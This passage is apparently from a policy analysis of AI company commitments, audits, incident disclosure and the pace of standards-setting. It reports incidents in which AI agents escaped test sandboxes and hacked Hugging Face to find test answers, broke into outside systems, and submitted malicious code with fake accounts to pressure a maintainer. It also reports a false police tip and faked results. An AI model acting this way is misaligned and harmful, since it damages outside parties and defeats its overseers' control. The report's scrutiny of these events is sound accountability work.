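The accord promises "independent" assessment but does not define the term. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not establish who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications. The objection is still sound, as the record of Gujarat's nominally independent auditors shows.

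Desai's examples show how an audit could mislead without containing a false statement. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit it, or agree with the auditor on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. The auditor would report honestly that it found no problems, and customers might take the report as approval of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties beforehand, use defined criteria, state what they left out and submit to an independent review of their work.

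One reply is that a two-page accord was not the place for such detail, and that the companies have agreed to meet and write standards. The planned authority could then define independence when it certifies auditors. This would be more convincing if the authority came first, but the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, quite possibly before it opens, and may be reluctant to replace any who later fall short of its rules.

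Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have made more specific promises. According to Nguyen, they have committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish their findings without the company's editorial control, apart from limited cuts to protect sensitive or legally privileged material. This would address two ways a company can weaken an audit, withholding evidence and softening the report, but the company could still choose an evaluator it expects to be friendly.

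Accountants are starting to sell audits of this sort. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Even quarterly tests may be too infrequent for frontier systems, because Brundage and colleagues expect audit findings to go out of date quickly.

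Stricter rules on independence would also cost more, and Desai accepts that smaller developers could not take part if assessments became too expensive. That concern hardly applies to the six signatories, which are among the world's richest or best-funded companies. For them, a vague definition mainly makes the promise harder to break. A company that hired an auditor with close business ties to it could still call the auditor independent, and the FTC or a court would find that claim hard to disprove.

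## Whether AI companies keep their commitments

No official body checks whether AI companies keep most of their voluntary promises, so university researchers and a non-profit have tried to, mainly by grading what the companies publish. The incidents of 2026 were a harder test because companies had to decide how much to reveal about their own failures.

### Three scorecards

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the eight promises that 16 companies had each made to the Biden White House. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

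All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Far fewer showed how they protect their model weights from theft, and at least ten scored zero on that promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may not explain the gap, since the forum includes some of the richest developers, which can afford to document their work. Wang and colleagues also could not tell which practices the companies would have adopted without promises.

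*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products. The score covers how a company built its model, how the model behaves and how people use it. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes in method. The researchers kept only 9 of their 100 criteria unchanged and made several others stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers gathered the evidence on six others themselves. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Amazon lost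 only 2 points and Anthropic 5 under the same new criteria, so the criteria alone probably do not explain Meta's fall.

Many of the 100 points, such as those for disclosing water use or an organisation chart, have little to do with safety. On the five criteria about risks, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% of the points, Google and Meta each earned 20%, and xAI earned none.

The most recent of the three scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations to keep control of far more capable AI.

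The grades partly reflect the institute's own views. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that kept all its commitments could still lose credit for not endorsing the statement.

| | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
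| What it measures | Promises to the White House | Disclosure about a company's main model | Safety practices in general |
| Companies | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| How it scores them | 30 yes-or-no questions | 100 criteria, one point each | Letter grades from seven experts |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | IBM, 95 points | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 points | Mistral, F |
| If a company publishes nothing | No credit | Usually no credit | Reviewers use their judgement |

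IBM scored close to full marks for transparency but 53% on the White House commitments. A customer deciding which company to trust therefore needs to check what each scorecard measures.

### What the scores cannot show

When a company scores zero on one of Wang and colleagues' questions, it may have broken its promise or kept it without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight promises required companies to report publicly. Companies also have good reason to keep some of their defences against theft secret. But at least one company satisfied each question about protecting model weights, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

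The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for instance, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wan and colleagues make some allowance for companies that cannot answer. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they use, so it earns the point if it admits this and names the supplier that would know. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, but only five replied. Its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on how three companies treat whistleblowers. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation.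 The institute also had to assume that what companies publish is true.

Outside graders cannot see a failure that a company has not disclosed. Using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its wide range of tests. By then, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment had found a way onto the internet without permission. The reviewers had no way of knowing about this access, which led to the most serious incident of the summer.

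### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. Several developers pledged in their safety frameworks to pause if their models came close to a level of danger they had defined, even if no one else paused. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped those pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

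Some companies cite competition as their reason for weakening commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing even if its competitors did not. Version 3.0 commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

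A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, so companies have a reason to make a pause conditional on others pausing too. Such a promise would still be useful if everyone could tell when the condition was met. But the institute found that the companies' recent statements in favour of a pause depend on firms in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. The statements do not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. All the companies can therefore support a pause without ever having to stop, as long as none of them has to go first.

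Some revisions made the frameworks stronger. Google DeepMind's framework now covers the risks of manipulation, misaligned models and the use of new models inside the company, and Anthropic committed to outside audits. The institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, which suggests that legislation can improve documents before it takes effect. Reviewers still found few numerical thresholds, and noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers.

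These revisions make compliance harder to score. A company that deleted its promise to pause could decline to pause and still comply fully with its current framework. A fairer record would include the old promises, when companies changed them and the reasons they gave, so that customers could see whether companies tended to drop promises just as they became difficult to keep.

### Who found the Hugging Face break-in

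In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
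| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal system and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
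| 19 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack and was the first to announce it. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who was responsible or whether the attackers had reached customers' data. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

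OpenAI saw warning signs for eight weeks before it understood what its agents were doing. It went public within about a day of finding the connection. In its report, OpenAI concedes that some of the warning signs could have led it to respond sooner.

The quick announcement is only weak evidence of candour, however, because OpenAI would probably have been exposed anyway. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems.

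OpenAI (2026) described its first account of the incident as preliminary and promised a technical report. Two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a meeting with journalists because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune (2026). AI executives called for more detail. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement, a contrast Forlini (2026) complained about in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face had less to lose by being open, since it was the victim.

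OpenAI kept its promise on 26 August. According to Fortune, it published a 37-page report that day, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI's report is much better evidence of candour than its first announcement, because in it the company disclosed the missed warnings of May and June, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering.

The outside analysis also had limits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. That is a short time to study an incident that developed over two months, and OpenAI chose the reviewers. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the analysis's conclusions, except where the analysis notes otherwise. Readers can therefore rely on it more than on OpenAI's account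 alone.

### Anthropic's reports and the police tip

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

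The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models, reported a separate case in which a Claude model, during a July test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers could compare the two accounts, which they cannot do when only the developer reports an incident.

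On 9 October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

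The police had marked the tip as spam, so it might never have become public without Anthropic's report. The disclosure is therefore good evidence of candour, though the delay is evidence of poor monitoring. False information about a murder can waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, so the police needed to know quickly, though the public could have waited for a full report. A standard for reporting incidents should therefore set one deadline for warning the people affected and another for publishing an explanation.

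### Pauses and other precautions

Companies also interrupted work on their models when no law required it. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Axios* had reported a two-week pause in August of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

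These pauses are stronger evidence than a promise to pause, because OpenAI gave up training time without waiting for its rivals to stop. They also weaken the argument that competition prevents a company from pausing alone. But each pause was short, and OpenAI decided when to stop and restart. The September pause could prevent further harm, but it followed a containment failure, so it did not show that OpenAI would stop because a model had become too capable.

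OpenAI made lasting changes as well. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers around them, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It has introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

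Reviewing models before staff use them addresses a weakness that the Future of Life Institute criticised in July, when OpenAI told it that outsiders had finished testing a model only after staff had used it widely. Outsiders could check whether the new review works if OpenAI published some of its safety cases and the number of models that failed or needed changes. If the review never delays a model, that might be because every model was safe or because the reviewers had no real power.

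Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. This should prevent the most obvious kind of further accident, but it makes some tests less realistic. The suspension was not an early response, because it came more than two months after Anthropic disclosed the first of its summer incidents.

### Checks from inside and outside

Employees often know about a problem before an auditor does. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

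The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

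The public evidence does not settle who is right. A researcher can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator, and a company can use such a rule to silence a critic. An independent finding on what the researchers shared, and whether OpenAI had authorised it, would help settle this. Whoever is right, the dispute could damage outside reviews if it makes other employees afraid to speak to reviewers. OpenAI was one of only two companies in the Future of Life Institute's index with a published whistleblowing policy, but the index's reviewers had already found its treatment of whistleblowers inconsistent with that policy.

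The Federal Trade Commission can obtain evidence that researchers cannot. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *Axios* then reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models.

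An inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law, but investigators could compare companies' public statements with their internal records from the time, which none of the three scorecards can do. An inquiry could also make companies less open if they conclude that publicly reporting an incident will lead to a subpoena. AI regulators could protect companies that report their own failures, as aviation regulators do for pilots, with exceptions for serious harm, deception and late reports.

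Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the confidential framework for the federal government's review of AI models. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but warned that a confidential process could erode public trust and give the largest AI companies an advantage over smaller ones.

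Even a public review needs enforcement. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also signed the letter, said that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to set measurement standards, tell the people concerned when a check fails and require companies to fix what the evaluators find. Without this, she warned, an evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

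### Candour or bad news

Honest incident reports could reduce trust by publicising failures, or raise it if customers come to believe the company will tell them when something goes wrong. Nobody appears to have measured which effect was stronger after the reports of 2026. A person could reasonably have both reactions, trusting Anthropic's account of an accident more and its control of its models less.

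As in aviation, a large number of incident reports may mean more incidents or more honest reporting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Ranking developers by how many incidents they have on such a list would penalise the most open ones.

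A better method is to estimate what share of its incidents a company reports, by checking how many of the incidents outsiders discover independently it had already reported. Suppose company A reports 40 incidents, and outsiders independently discover 10, of which 8 are among the 40. Company A then seems to report about 80% of its incidents, so it has probably had about 50. Company B reports only 5, and outsiders also discover 10 there, of which one is among the 5. B therefore seems to report about 10% of its incidents and has probably also had about 50, even though the number of reports alone would make it look eight times as safe as A.

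Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by tagging the animals in one catch and counting how many tagged animals turn up in the next. The estimate would be rougher for AI because outsiders mostly notice conspicuous incidents, which companies are also more likely to find. This would make companies look more candid than they are. The method would also fail if companies reported incidents only after hearing that an outsider had found them.

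Each report should therefore say when the incident began, who first noticed it and when, when the company warned the people affected, and when it told the public. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. Outsiders could then check the company's dates.

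The record should also include the number of tests a company ran, since a company that doubles its testing may find more faults without becoming less safe. Repeated failures are more worrying than a higher fault count. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, after fixing the weakness it had found, and agents reached the internet again the next day. In September, another of its models gained limited internet access.

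## Whether standards can keep pace with AI

A committee would have to write a common format for incident reports, and an international standard can take three years. Anthropic, by comparison, disclosed four break-ins by its models within six weeks. A company can follow an outdated standard perfectly and still miss a new danger, and customers may keep trusting a certificate after the test behind it has stopped being informative.

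### The stages of an international standard

In their joint directives, ISO/IEC (2026) set out six stages for a standard, after an optional preliminary one.

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National standards bodies vote on whether to start, and at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee is in a hurry |
| Preparatory | The experts write a working draft | No fixed length |
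| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts until the chair judges that they agree | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

At their usual length, the votes and comment periods take 38 weeks, however quickly the experts write the draft. Committees also have to respond to every comment. They can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

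ISO and the IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless its committee gets a one-time extension of up to a year. The 36 months begin only when national bodies accept the proposal, and a committee may already have studied the subject for two years by then. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a course from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge, gives up to 36 months for the default path and nine months for the shortest. An older ISO planner has a three-year default track and a two-year accelerated one.

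### One European standard in 41 months

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in regulated products. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025 |
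| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission sets a new deadline of August 2025, which they also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| June 2026 | The EU gives final approval to postponing the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt their first standard for the Act, EN 18286 |
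| October 2026 | The EU cites EN 18286, which makes it a harmonised standard |

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU's member states approved in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. Duties for uses such as hiring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. Without them, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required.

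Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which punctual standards would not fix. But even the extra time may be too short. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a new standard has no legal effect until the Commission has checked it against the Act. EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July and cited on 14 October, about three months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At that rate, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by early September 2027 for the EU to cite them before the first duties begin, and companies would then have no time to prepare.

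Standards are further behind for general-purpose models, the fast-changing kind used in chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, which change the fastest. It refers their developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### How fast a test wears out

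FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. An ISO committee that had started work in July 2025 and needed the full three years would publish its standard in July 2028, almost two years after the best models had passed its threshold.

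Older tests stayed useful for longer. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from its publication in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

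Whether saturation ruins a threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If a score means that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, it is just as alarming when every model reaches it, and every developer should then have the safeguards. But a saturated test can't measure how far beyond the threshold a model has gone, so it can't help decide when stronger safeguards are due. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models fails completely once every model passes it. FrontierMath tests mathematics rather than danger, and safety tests may saturate more slowly, but the people who draft them can't count on them staying useful for three years.

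### Slow consensus

ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest. A committee's leaders can overrule an objector after a serious attempt to resolve the dispute. A draft then needs two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against it.

The European committee for AI, known as JTC 21, has an unusually large and varied membership. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, lists the difficulty of reaching agreement among so many parties as one cause of the delay. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the two organisations' emergency measures. A small group of experts already on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that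 did well in the public enquiry would skip the final vote. The committee would save comments from the enquiry for the next version.

The law firm CMS reports that supporters thought this balanced urgency with openness, while some of the drafters warned that it would seriously harm standard-setting. The drafters' worry is reasonable, since a company that points out a fault during the enquiry may still have to comply with the faulty version.

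Formal procedure accounts for only part of the 41 months. EN 18286 reached public enquiry at the end of October 2025, about 29 months after the Commission's request. The enquiry, adoption, Commission review and citation then took just under a year. Skipping a vote shortens that last year, but not the much longer period in which experts were trying to agree on a draft.

### Immature measurement

EN 18286 covers quality management, which other industries have practised for decades. According to CMS, the drafts that needed rescuing cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The same committee worked on both under the same rules, which suggests that the subject matter caused much of the difference. Smith similarly argues that the EU asked for standards in areas where nobody yet had an established method.

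An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows the difficulty. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) observes that his call left open how to measure the speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues for comparing companies' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

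A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers try to reduce during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do.

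Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks like MMLU. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in perplexity have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the field needs better measures and welcomes perplexity as one good candidate.

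Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives the details:

- Loss leaves out progress from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
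- A company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. This would cost it almost nothing.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments of this kind contributed to some of its recent incidents.

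In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much the gap in coverage matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect, but customers would be wrong to assume that the limit had stopped progress.

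The exchange also raised the practical problem that OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, which its competitors can't see. A common limit would need a shared text that no company had trained on and a correction for the different ways companies divide text into tokens.

Progress in pretraining loss has become hard to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, a fall that would have taken three years, the length of a full ISO cycle, takes about five months. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, but a committee that had used the old trend to space its limits would have been badly wrong.

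The proposal, OpenAI's data, Anthropic's data and a detailed rebuttal all appeared within 12 days. ISO allows about seven times as long for one enquiry vote, so slow procedure didn't cause the two companies' disagreement. They also disagree less than it may seem, because Pachocki wanted other measurements in addition to loss, and Kaplan proposed three: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

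Those measures are not ready for a standard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but this estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. When METR studied the same question at Anthropic, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

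### Conflicting interests

Some evidence exists, but companies have reasons to withhold it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures shows competitors where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

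Companies also have an interest in which measure becomes the standard. A limit on loss would first restrict the company with the best pretraining, while a limit on finished models would sooner restrict the company best at reinforcement learning. A committee of developers would therefore have trouble telling technical objections from commercial ones. Kaplan's objections could still be right, and anyone can check them against OpenAI's models.

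In Europe, outsiders have complained that they can't see whose interests shape the drafts. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC respond to such criticism by pointing to the committee's wide membership, which includes small firms, academics and non-profit groups. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had nevertheless asked the Commission to improve transparency. More openness might slow the work further, but it would help outsiders judge whether a delay came from a hard problem or from a company that benefits from waiting.

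Competing interests are far easier to reconcile when a standard benefits everyone who adopts it. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools, and its competitor OpenAI adopted it four months later. If 10 applications each need to work with 100 tools, developers have to build 1,000 separate connections without a common format. With one, they only have to add support for it 110 times, once for each application and each tool. The next application to adopt the format can use all 100 tools immediately, and its adoption makes the format more valuable to toolmakers.

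Companies have less incentive to adopt a safety standard than they had to adopt the protocol. A company that adopts a safety standard pays for the tests and may release its product later, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals who share the industry's reputation. The protocol's rapid spread is therefore no reason to expect a safety standard to spread as fast, unless buyers, insurers or the law make adoption worthwhile. Speed also left the protocol's first version without a standard way to check who was allowed to connect to a remote tool, and the developers added one only in March 2025.

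### Faster ways to set standards

A process standard can outlast any single test. It can require a developer to choose a current test, explain the choice and act on the result, rather than reach a fixed score on FrontierMath, so it still applies after a benchmark saturates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes that standard as covering how AI system providers in any sector define, run and maintain their quality management.

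Codes of practice don't require consensus. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, taking comments from hundreds of participants but deciding on the text themselves. Work began in September 2024, and the Commission published the code less than ten months later, in July 2025, though this was two months late. Such codes have weaker standing than formal standards, both in law and among companies, since Meta could decline to sign this one.

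ISO and the IEC also have a faster option. If experts can't settle every technical issue in time, their committee can publish a Technical Specification, such as the 2022 document on measuring classifiers, while work on a full standard continues. Companies can then try out a method before certification requires it, which suits a young field better than waiting for agreement.

NIST has tried to speed up the start of the process. In 2025 it began piloting "zero drafts", early texts that it opens to public comment and then offers to standards bodies. This could spare a committee much of the preparatory stage, and in Europe the time before the public enquiry was the longest part of the process. It would help most where experts already know what to write but nobody has written it down, such as how to document a dataset. On a question like the perplexity dispute, a NIST draft would let experts start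 debating sooner, but they would still have to resolve the disagreement themselves.

AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents rely on quarterly tests, which update the evidence rather than the text of the standard. Desai sees these tests as a way to follow risks as they change. Quarterly testing would have caught the rise in FrontierMath scores in four or five steps, whereas a three-year certificate would have missed it. But if a developer replaces its model the day after a test, customers may rely on an outdated result for almost three months. Testing again after every major change, with quarterly tests as a minimum, would close most of that gap. Repeating a saturated test would not help, so the certifier also has to revise its tests.

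### Paperwork and premature rules

Critics say process standards certify paperwork, and evidence from other industries supports this criticism. Auditing chemical companies' management systems had no clear effect on their emissions, and a management inspection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed the risk of serious equipment failures. An AI developer could similarly meet a quality management standard with extensive documentation even if its test was too easy.

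The auditor can make this harder. Before testing, a developer could record what result would stop a release, and the auditor could check whether it followed that rule. The auditor could also repeat a random sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Both checks examine a decision or a result rather than a description of a routine, and neither depends on a particular benchmark. They would add to the cost, and repeating a test doesn't correct a flawed method, so even with a process standard, somebody still has to develop better tests.

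The opposite danger is that an early standard locks in a poor method. Once companies have built their systems around a test and auditors have trained their staff in it, both have a reason to defend it. If a regulator had written MMLU into law in 2020, companies might still be paying for a test on which about one question in fifteen is faulty. The European plan to defer comments to the next version carries the same risk, because companies will have invested in the first by then.

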